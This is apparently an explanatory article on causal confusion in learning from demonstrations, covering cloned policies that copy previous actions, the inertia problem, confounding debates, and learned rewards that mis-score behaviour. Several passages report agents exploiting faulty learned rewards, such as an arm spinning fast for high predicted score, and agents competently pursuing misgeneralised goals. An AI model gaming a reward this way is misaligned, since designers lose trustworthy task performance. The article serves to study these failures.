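# Causal confusion between incidental habits and goals in learning from demonstrations

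## What does it mean for a learner to mistake a habit for a goal?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone who already has it, rather than from rules written by an engineer. Researchers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. The records always include things that aren't part of the skill, such as the person's habits, local customs and visible signs that the task is finished, and these can accompany success as reliably as the parts that matter. A learner that relies on one of these extras has mistaken an incidental cue for a cause or a goal. This error is usually called causal confusion. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, also call it causal misidentification, which they define as the failure of a copied policy because it is based on the wrong causes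 of the expert's actions.

### How machines learn from recordings

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task. Some demonstrations include the actions as numbers, such as the steering angle or the movement of each joint, and others are only video. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstration" only for recordings with actions and calls the rest observations, but the broader sense is more convenient when much of the material is video. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that video from a camera worn by a person contains no robot commands, shows hands that move differently from a gripper, has a different viewpoint from the robot's, and does not fully determine the contact forces.

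A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes in an observation and outputs an action. The simplest way to learn one from demonstrations is behavioural cloning. Each moment of a recording pairs an observation with the action the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the network until it predicts the action from the observation. This procedure never uses the demonstrator's goal. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that cloning tends to need a lot of data because errors compound. A small mistake puts the learner in a situation the demonstrator never faced, and its next prediction is worse.

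Reward learning first infers a reward, which is a function that scores behaviour, and then uses reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a high score) to find a policy that scores well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference as learning why the expert acts in a certain way instead of how. The reward can be inferred from several kinds of evidence.

- **Demonstrations.** Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. A great many rewards usually pass that test, including one that gives zero to everything. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* has a name for this, degeneracy, and offers heuristics for choosing among the candidates.
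- **Comparisons.** In the method of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person looks at two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Training then fits a reward $r$ to the choices. In a common version the probability that clip B beats clip A is $e^{r(B)}/(e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)})$, so the fit raises the scores of winners relative to losers.
- **An expert-versus-agent classifier.** Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner earns reward by passing for the expert. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the reward $-\log(1-D(s))$, where $D(s)$ is the discriminator's estimate that the scene $s$ came from the expert. Any visible difference will serve the discriminator, whether or not it has to do with the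 task.
- **Video.** A progress model watches a task and estimates how far along it is, and that estimate becomes the reward. According to Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, the most common way to produce training labels without human annotators is to treat later frames of successful recordings as closer to completion. This is cheap, and it assumes that progress keeps pace with the clock.

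### Tea in a staff kitchen

Suppose a company wants a robot that makes tea, so it films people making tea a few hundred times in its staff kitchen. Some attempts fail because the kettle never boils or the tea spills on the counter. A few practised people make nearly all the good tea, and they share some habits. After stirring, they tap the spoon on the rim of the cup. They set the cup down with its handle to the right, because that is how cups go on the trays in that building. When the tea is ready, they step back out of the camera's view. In the failed clips, nobody taps the spoon, the handle points in any direction, and the person is still at the counter with a cloth when the recording stops.

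The company wants hot, drinkable tea, so all of these extras are incidental cues, meaning that they accompany success in the data but aren't part of what the company wants. They have different origins. The tap is a personal habit. The handle follows a convention, an arrangement that a group keeps to even though another would have worked as well. People ordinarily step back when they finish a job, and this becomes a cue only because the camera's view has an edge.

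In these clips, tapping and good tea are correlated, so seeing a tap is a reason to expect better tea. The correlation doesn't establish whether tapping improves the tea. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) distinguish seeing from doing. They write $P(y \mid x)$ for the chance of $y$ given that one observes $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for the chance of $y$ if one makes $x$ happen. Their example of doing is a driver who asks, "If I brake hard, will my car avoid an accident?" Counting how often hard braking and accidents occur together may not answer this, since drivers brake hard when an accident is already likely.

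A causal diagram keeps track of the difference by drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the tea clips it can be as small as this:

tap ← practice → good tea → stepping out of view

Practice leads people to make good tea, and in this kitchen it also goes with the tap, since the experienced tea makers picked up the habit from one another. Practice is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both the cue and the outcome, so that they are correlated although neither causes the other. The handle would also be an effect of practice, because people who have been in the building for a long time know the rule about trays. Stepping out of view is an effect of having finished.

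An intervention means setting one of these things by hand and seeing what changes. If the practised people leave out the tap, the tea is as good as before. If someone calls them away from the counter halfway through, they have stepped back but there is no tea. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) gives an example of the same contrast from biology. Two genes correlate with a trait, one because it causes the trait and the other because something else affects both that gene and the trait. Only knocking out the first reduces the trait. The correlations alone did not show which gene was the cause. This is why, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) puts it, a causal model contains more information than a statistical one.

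### When the cue and the goal separate

Relying on the tap does no harm as long as the robot faces exactly what the clips show. Problems start with distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner meets in use. A new kitchen with paper cups is one source of shift, and the learner's own behaviour is another. De Haan and colleagues stress that the expert chose every action in the demonstrations, while in use the imitator chooses, and its choices change what it sees next. Sooner or later the learner meets a discordant case, in which the incidental cue and the goal call for different behaviour.

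A policy cloned from the clips will tap the spoon, since that is what people did after stirring. This takes a second with a china cup and may spill some tea from a full paper one. Worse, the policy may learn the wrong cue for its next action. In the clips people lift the cup straight after the tap, so "the spoon has just touched the rim" predicts lifting about as well as "the tea has brewed" does, and it may well be easier to detect. A robot that has learned the contact rule takes the tea away too soon if the spoon touches the rim early, and leaves a finished cup standing if nothing touches the rim. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes only when its dashboard brake light is on. Similarly, an empty cup with its handle to the right looks rather like the end of a clip, so the policy may do nothing, as people did when the clips ended.

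The reward learner has a different problem, and I'd expect most readers to underrate it.

Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring behaviour, and nothing confines the search to situations the clips cover. If a reward fitted to comparisons gives some credit for the handle, the robot can collect that credit by turning an empty cup. If an expert-versus-agent classifier has learned that expert clips end with a deserted counter, it accepts a deserted counter as expert work. A progress model trained on the order of frames may rate an empty scene as nearly complete, and a robot on wheels can produce one in two seconds. A cloned policy encounters discordant cases by accident, whereas optimisation drives the robot towards them wherever the cue is easier to produce than the goal. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports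 this effect in simulated robot tasks, where optimising a faulty learned reward moved the policy away from the reward's training data and towards behaviour with a high predicted score but a low true one.

Real robots make this kind of error. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and instruction. π0 is a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that is built on a pretrained image-and-text model and takes camera images and an instruction as input and outputs actions. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first instruction. In the training data, the viewpoint identified the task just as reliably as the instruction did, and the policy relied on the viewpoint.

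### Why a held-out test does not catch it

Overfitting is a more familiar error than causal confusion. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its particular training examples, so it does badly on fresh examples from the same source. Engineers check for this by testing the model on data held back from training. That check is nearly useless against causal confusion, because the held-out data contains the same misleading cue. If the tea company sets aside every fifth clip, the practised people tap their spoons in those clips too.

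Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the difference with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like. A network could solve the original problem using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures of the original kind can show which one it uses.

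Tien and colleagues found the same pattern in learned rewards. They call it reward misidentification, which occurs when a learned reward predicts held-out judgements well but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. In one of their tasks, a simulated arm has to reach a target. They trained the reward on 52,326 comparisons, with preferences computed from a known true reward so that they could check the result against it. The learned reward scored the better of two unseen trajectories higher 96.6% of the time. But a policy optimised for it mostly spun the arm very fast, and reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy optimised for the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning a far higher score than competent reaching, so the poor behaviour was not simply a failure of optimisation.

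The standard remedies for overfitting do not solve this problem either. Żołna and colleagues artificially varied the training images in all their adversarial imitation experiments, and found this necessary to stop the discriminator from overfitting. With this variation, an agent trained by the ordinary version of the method could lift a block, but it failed when extra blocks were on the table. Generic regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, cannot remove a feature that differs systematically between expert and learner. Żołna and colleagues add that it may make the problem worse, because the irrelevant feature is often the simpler one.

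### Skill in the wrong direction

A confused learner can also be skilled. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it around the obstacles just as deftly and kept losing reward, although it could observe the losses. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This second failure was simple incompetence, and it lost much less reward. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores zero or one in this game, while the agent that followed the wrong bot scored well below zero.

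*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Unlike the tea robot, this agent learned by reinforcement from a correct reward, but it also shows that a learner can competently pursue the wrong goal. Making such a system more competent need not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of the world and a learned reward, and concludes that if the reward is biased, a better model of the world could make the policy better at planning towards the wrong goal.

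### Incidental to whom?

Xing and colleagues define the cues to avoid by dividing everything in an observation into factors that causally influence the correct action and factors that do not. They show that a shortcut can arise when the two kinds of factor are not independent in the training data. The definition is useful, but it assumes that somebody has already decided what the correct action is. Geirhos and colleagues say of their stars-and-moons example that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

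In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether the agent had learned the wrong goal depends on whether its designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and its training would have been the same in either case.

In the staff kitchen, the cup's handle points to the right because of the trays, so its direction is a habit. In a care home where a resident can grip only with the right hand, pointing the handle to the right is part of the goal of serving tea properly, and a robot that ignored it would be making a mistake. If the clips from the two places matched frame for frame, as they could, a likelihood calculation would not favour habit or goal, and the robot's builders would have to find out from the people who drink the tea.

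## How does a policy that copies actions come to rely on the wrong cue?

A cloned policy can come to rely on any input that helps predict the demonstrator's next action. De Haan and colleagues compare two driving models that have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. Model A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Model B sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only Model B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the indicator is on, and the indicator comes on only when the car is already braking.

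A had all the information B had, plus an extra input. A learner normally needs some extra data or computing time to learn to ignore a useless input. Here, though, the extra input makes the finished policy worse. De Haan and colleagues treat this pattern, in which more information leads to worse behaviour once the situation shifts, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

### Two effects of the same past moment

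The indicator predicts braking because both depend on what happened a moment earlier:

indicator now ← previous scene and action → pedestrian now → braking now

A pedestrian who was in the road a tenth of a second ago is usually still there. The driver braked for the pedestrian then, which lit the brake indicator, and is braking for the same pedestrian now. The indicator does not cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues write the observation at time $t$ as a list of features $X^t$, some of which cause the expert's action $A^t$ while the rest are nuisance variables. They call the combination of the previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, the confounder.

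Once the policy is driving, the indicator shows the policy's own previous action, whether or not there was a reason for it. The pedestrian is still as good a reason to brake as before. To keep working after this change, the policy needs to model $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, which describes how the expert would respond if someone set the features by hand. If someone switched the indicator on while the road was empty, the expert wouldn't brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can correctly predict the expert's response to all such interventions only if it has the right causal graph.

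To produce the effect on demand, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the observations in several control tasks: MountainCar (an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was one more number among the measurements, in a position not given to the learner. In the games, it was a small white digit in the corner of the screen. The comparison policies received random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen in the games. They had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, which came from programs trained by reinforcement learning.

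A competent player doesn't need the digit showing the previous action, but that action is very informative about the next one. In MountainCar, the previous action carries 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action. The two quantities that the expert responds to carry 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so a ranking by association alone would place the previous action above one of the true causes.

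All the policies predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the cue approached the expert's score, while those with the cue needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, the policy with the cue had the lower validation loss but earned less reward when it played, so choosing between the two by held-out error would have selected the worse player.

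### A driving experiment that nobody had rigged

The researchers planted the cue in these benchmarks, so the results show that the error can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues turned to a driving experiment designed for another purpose. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames recorded while the game's navigation system drove. Each policy received the view through the windscreen and a computed overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. Some versions of the overhead view also included a trail of the car's recent positions.

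| Overhead view | Own history | Perplexity on withheld data | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Facing direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

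De Haan and colleagues reproduce the upper pair of rows. Perplexity here measures how badly the policy predicts withheld expert actions, and history lowered it. But when the policy drove, history roughly doubled the collisions and cut the distance between interventions by almost half. The game's driver intervened when the car had got stuck or had not moved for 30 seconds, so a policy that stops and fails to start again would do badly on this measure.

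The results varied a lot between runs. For instance, the collision figure with history in the upper pair has a standard deviation of 5.72. But the lower pair shows the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to behavioural cloning overfitting to the expert's data distribution. That is fair if it means that the policy works only in the expert's situations. It isn't overfitting in the usual sense, because the policies with history did better on data they had never seen.

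### Why repeating the last action scores so well

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that in a large class of cases the wrong cue is the expert's previous action. They call a learner that relies on this cue a "copycat".

Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, then drives for another 30 after the light turns green. At ten frames a second, the recording contains 300 frames labelled "brake" followed by 300 labelled "throttle". A policy that repeats the previous action gets one frame wrong, the one where the driver switches. A policy that looks at the light but misreads it once in a hundred frames gets about six wrong. The policy that repeats actions has the lower average error, so training favours it, as would a test on held-out recordings from other junctions.

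The network can infer the previous action without receiving it as a separate input. Two consecutive frames show whether the car is moving and whether it is speeding up, which usually reveals what the driver just did. Wen and colleagues therefore expect a policy to copy the previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the observations reveal past actions. Smooth driving and smooth arm movements meet the first condition almost by definition.

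In use, the policy infers its own previous action from the last two frames. It starts at the red light with the brake on, infers from the motionless view that it has been braking, and brakes again. When the light turns green, the view is still motionless, so it keeps braking. The policy got only one frame wrong in training, but that was the only frame that mattered for crossing the junction, and it now makes the same mistake every time that frame occurs.

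To test the diagnosis, Wen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of consecutive observations in six simulated robot tasks. They then trained a separate small network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. A policy that merely continues what it has been doing should be easy to predict this way. In all six tasks, the cloned policy was more predictable than the expert. The network's error in predicting the cloned policy was about a third of its error for the expert in HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and about a fortieth in Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah policies never started to move from rest, and a simulated walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

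Greater predictability isn't conclusive evidence, since a clone that averaged out random variation in the expert's movements would also look smoother. Wen and colleagues add that the clone tended to fall furthest short of the expert on the tasks with the most repetition, though a pattern across six tasks is only suggestive.

Their results also show that more information does not always make a policy worse. The experiments hid the robots' velocities, so a single observation lacked information that the expert had used. Adding a second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks. In HalfCheetah, the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. The policies with history still fell well short of the expert in most tasks. Instead of removing the history, Wen and colleagues changed the training so that the network kept less information about the previous action.

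### A stopped car stays stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of the problem that occurs even without a history of frames. Their policies drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and received one camera image, a turn instruction and the car's current speed. Without the current speed, a network cannot tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach its target speed. In the recordings, however, a car at zero speed is nearly always waiting for something and will still be waiting in the next frame, so zero speed predicts no throttle. A policy that has learned this rule has trouble moving again after it stops, whether it stopped for a light or for no good reason. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

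Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. They counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car had stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. One plausible reason is that extra hours of ordinary driving add far more examples of common behaviour, such as waiting at lights, than of rare reactions. Codevilla and colleagues give this reason for the general decline in performance they saw.

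The effect varied with the town and weather. Exact percentages are available for timeouts, a broader category than inertia failures. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, timeouts rose from 4% of episodes for a policy trained on 10 hours to 42% for one trained on 100 hours, and successful trips fell from about 91% to 55%. In the same town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 12.67% to 7.67%. In the training town, they hardly changed. Results also varied between two policies that differed only in their random seed, as one had more collisions and the other stopped more often when there was no threat.

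In the unfamiliar town and weather, the 100-hour policy crossed 78% of traffic lights on red, compared with 64% for the 10-hour policy, even though it timed out far more often. In the training conditions, the extra data cut these violations from 47% to 27%. So in the new conditions the 100-hour policy stopped more than the 10-hour policy but obeyed fewer lights. This suggests that its stopping depended less on the lights than on its own low speed.

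These older experiments all ran in simulators. Wen and colleagues' networks took two sets of joint positions as input, and Codevilla and colleagues used a 34-layer image network. None of the policies was a vision-language-action model, so the percentages are not failure rates for robots in 2026. The mechanism is less dependent on the period, because any policy that receives its recent frames or its own speed, and learns from people who move smoothly, still meets both of Wen and colleagues' conditions.

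### Was anything confounded?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that a cloned policy can rely on the wrong cue, but reject de Haan and colleagues' explanation that confounding is the cause. A confounder causes problems in causal inference when it is unrecorded. The confounder de Haan and colleagues propose, the previous observation and action, is in the recordings, and the learner sees everything that influenced the expert. Ordinary cloning therefore converges on the expert's policy, given unlimited data that covers every situation.

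In the brake indicator example, some demonstration frames show the driver just beginning to brake, with a pedestrian in view and the indicator still dark, while others show the driver about to release the brake, with the road clear and the indicator still lit. The indicator rule gets all of these discordant cases wrong and the pedestrian rule gets none wrong, so only the pedestrian rule would remain if training reduced the error to zero. The policy can learn the indicator rule when training stops short of that, either because such frames are too scarce or because the network cannot represent the expert's rule. The remaining error is then concentrated in the frames where the driver changes action.

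On this account, the underlying problem is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a policy's inputs, which here is driven by feedback from the policy's own actions. Spencer and colleagues let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a wrong action in a situation from the demonstrations, and $T$ the number of steps in the task. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, and the total number of errors can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. With 1,000 steps and one error per thousand, this bound is 1,000, so the policy could be wrong at every step. If the expert were available to correct the policy in the situations it actually reached, and each mistake were easy to repair, the bound would be $T\epsilon$, or one error.

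How much of this gap appears in practice depends on the regime.

- **Easy.** The network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Enough data brings $\epsilon$ to zero, and cloning succeeds.
- **Goldilocks.** The network cannot match the expert exactly, but the expert has visited every situation that the learner will reach, if only rarely. If the learner visits no situation more than $C$ times as often as the expert did, and a wrong action costs at most $u$, cloning's extra cost is at most $TCu\epsilon$ (or $T^2\epsilon$, if that is smaller). Cloning is tolerable when $C$ is small. With a simulator, Spencer and colleagues can remove the factor $C$ without asking the expert anything further.
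- **Hard.** The network cannot match the expert and will reach situations that the expert never visited. Cloning can then fail badly, and only further access to the expert helps.

They also checked the benchmarks. With 25 expert trajectories and thorough training, plain cloning came within the expert's margin of error on nearly every standard task. In Hopper it scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. When they added the previous action to the input, as de Haan and colleagues had done, scores improved very slightly in MountainCar and Reacher, a simple arm task. Walker2d fell from 5,349 to 4,451 and Ant from 3,353 to 2,919, with a wide spread in both, but performance didn't collapse on any task. They report that cloning also gave reasonable results in other experiments where it had looked weak, including those of de Haan and colleagues, after stronger optimisation with different networks.

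This is good evidence that the 2019 benchmarks do not contain a confounder in the strict sense, and parts of the 2019 results are consistent with it. Some of the policies with the planted cue caught up when they had more demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues also found that the cue made no significant difference to generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains on the learner's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

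The CARLA results fit this explanation less well. In the easy regime, ten times as much data should have helped, but in the hardest CARLA test it hurt. CARLA was probably never in the easy regime, because the demonstrator was a program that knew the map and the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the learner had one image, a speed and a turn instruction. No network could have matched the demonstrator everywhere from those inputs. This changes the dispute, because Spencer and colleagues agree that a truly hidden confounder would spoil cloning even with unlimited data.

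### A policy's own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) examines what happens when a model predicts the expert perfectly but the expert had information that the model lacks. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on many recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

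Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability one half. It then treats its choice as it would treat the expert's and concludes that the prize must be in box 1. It predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what follows. The model updates by

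$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The middle factor is the evidence that the choice of action gives about $\theta$. It should be included when the action was chosen by an expert who knew $\theta$. If the model chose the action without knowing $\theta$, the action is an intervention, $do(a)$, and the factor must be removed.

The same arithmetic can produce inertia. Suppose one stretch of road in ten has a hazard that the driver knows about but the camera cannot show. At each step, the driver brakes with probability 0.9 if there is a hazard and 0.1 if there isn't. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly starts with an 18% chance of braking. If it brakes once and updates on its own action as if the driver had taken it, its estimate of the hazard rises from 10% to 50%, and its chance of braking again rises to 50%. After a second brake,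 the figures are 90% and 82%, although nothing about the road has changed. More recordings would not correct these updates, because they are exactly right for predicting a human driver.

This account predicts that even a network with no prediction error can fail. Spencer and colleagues would expect such a network to succeed if it saw everything the expert saw. The account also predicts that copying works when the learner can see the facts the expert acted on, because the learner's own actions then add no information about them. Copying should also come close to working when the observations are rich enough for the learner to infer those facts. Ortega and colleagues distinguish their problem from confounding in recorded data, because the mistake arises when the model acts and the recordings may be faultless.

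### Wind in the recordings

Sometimes the wrong cue comes from noise in the recorded actions. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot trying to fly a small drone in a straight line on a windy day. The log records the drone's actual heading, which is the pilot's intended heading plus the effect of the wind. When a gust pushes the drone left for more than one time step, the data show a drone that is already on the left turning further left. A cloned policy may learn to do the same, although the pilot never intended it. Recordings of a driver whose car has sticky brakes would have a similar problem.

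In the equations, the recorded action is $a_t = \pi_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t-1}$, where $\pi_E(s_t)$ is the action the expert intends in state $s_t$ and the $u$ terms are noise, such as gusts of wind. The state $s_t$ results from the previous action, which also contained $u_{t-1}$. The noise $u_{t-1}$ therefore affects both the policy's input, $s_t$, and the action it learns to predict, $a_t$.

The simplest case can be worked by hand. Let $s$ be the drone's sideways offset, let each recorded action move it by that amount, so that $s_t = s_{t-1} + a_{t-1}$, and let the pilot aim to remove a fraction $k$ of the offset at every step, so that $\pi_E(s) = -ks$. If the gusts are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the offset has variance $2\sigma^2/k$ and its covariance with $u_{t-1}$ is $\sigma^2$. A straight line fitted to unlimited data then has the slope

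$$-k + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2/k} = -\frac{k}{2}.$$

The clone corrects exactly half as hard as the pilot did, however strong the gusts were. In the same wind, the variance of its offset is twice the pilot's.

On this account, cloning succeeds when the noise at each step is independent of the noise before it, because no gust then affects both the state and the action. If the noise persists from one step to the next, extra recordings make the estimate more precise but don't correct its error. Asking the pilot what they would do from a given state would give the right answer. Swamy and colleagues agree with Spencer and colleagues that the 2019 experiments show strong covariate shift and no actual confounder. They suggest that persistent noise may explain the repeated actions that several other groups had seen in practice.

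Later work combines these cases. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) allows for both hidden variables that the expert sees and responds to and noise that the expert's policy ignores. The windy drone is the special case in which the expert has no private knowledge. Shao (2025) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that if the expert knew something the logs leave out, the policy needs history, because past observations may be the learner's only way to recover that information. But the confounding noise can still mislead a policy that uses history. Removing past observations would have helped the drivers in Grand Theft Auto V, but it doesn't solve the problem in general.

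Recent experiments in simulation suggest that hidden confounders and compounding errors can affect the same policy. In one task in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), a four-legged robot walks through a maze. The expert can see which way the robot is facing, but the learner cannot. The learner has a compass, but wind disturbs the reading and also pushes the robot. In the demonstrations, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a policy that relies on the compass turns the robot into the walls, and the standard imitation methods almost never succeeded.

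Tagor and colleagues built these confounders into the tasks on purpose, so the near-zero scores don't indicate how common such failures are on real robots. The results after they removed the misleading inputs are more informative. Plain cloning on the remaining inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's performance in a medium-sized maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps. It reached 71.2% in a large maze of about 700 steps and 30.8% in a maze for a humanoid robot, with more than 1,000 steps. Without the compass to mislead the policy, small errors still carried the robot off the expert's path, and they had more time to do so in the longer mazes.

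## What do learned reward functions pick up instead of the goal?

A policy trained on a reward practises in the situations its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover from small errors like those that sent the cloned robots into the maze walls. This works only if the reward is accurate in those situations, and the data used to learn a reward often contains very few of them. The reward may give credit for something irrelevant, such as the speed of a joint. It may also use a relevant measurement in the wrong form, which is harder to spot.

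### Two rewards that fit the same comparisons

Tien and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm that brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. Its reward came from comparisons between pairs of attempts, fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula given earlier for the chance that clip B beats clip A. The score $r$ of an attempt is the sum of its scores at every step, and training looks for the reward that maximises the likelihood

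$$L(r)=\prod_{(A,B)}\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\prod_{(A,B)}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}},$$

where B is the preferred attempt in each pair. Only differences in score matter.

For simplicity, suppose the reward depends only on where the spoon stops. Let $d$ be its position in tens of centimetres, positive in front of the face, zero at the mouth and negative behind the head. The two candidate rewards are $-|d|$, the negative of the absolute distance from the mouth, and $-d$, the negative of the signed distance.

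| Spoon stops at | Score with $-\lvert d\rvert$ | Score with $-d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 (the mouth) | 0 | 0 |
| −2 (behind the head) | −2 | +2 |

If the training data contains only the attempts that stop at 3, 2 and 1, and the person always prefers the closer one, the three comparisons have a likelihood of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.47 under both the signed-distance and absolute-distance rewards. More attempts that stop in front of the face would not distinguish the two rewards. But only the absolute distance penalises overshooting. The signed distance gives a spoon behind the head a higher score than a spoon in the mouth.

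A single comparison could reveal the difference. If the person prefers stopping at 1 to stopping at −2, that choice has a probability of 0.73 under the absolute distance and 0.05 under the signed one. But a held-out test may still fail to reveal the error. If overshooting occurs in 2% of the test pairs, the signed reward can get all of those pairs wrong and still be 98% accurate.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a general condition for avoiding this kind of ambiguity. Every combination of the features that could matter must have some chance of appearing in the comparisons. Features that always change together cannot be told apart, and those that nearly always change together require a lot of data to separate. In the feeding task, the missing combination is a spoon that travels far enough to reach the mouth and then keeps going.

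### Accurate rewards and failed policies

Tien and colleagues ran the experiment on feeding, on the reaching task described earlier (Reacher, which has a two-jointed arm) and on Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. They took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions with random ones, at six levels from none to all. This gave them 324 attempts. They paired each attempt with every other and used the true reward to label the resulting 52,326 comparisons. A separate test set had 1,770 comparisons among 60 new attempts.

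They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success, policy trained on the learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success, policy trained on the true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
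| Learned reward's score for the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward's score for the first policy | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward's score for the second policy | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |

In all three tasks, not only in Reacher, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score.

The spinning arm in Reacher came largely from a weak correlation. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, but fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training attempts, so the network learned to reward speed slightly. Suppose a learned reward subtracts one point per unit of distance and adds 0.1 points per unit of speed. If speeds in the training clips differ by at most two units, speed changes a score by no more than 0.2 points and hardly affects any comparison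 between clips. But a policy that reaches a speed of 50 units gains five points, which may be more than it could gain by approaching the target.

The Reacher reward also wrongly rose as the fingertip moved away from the target along one axis and as effort at one of the two joints increased.

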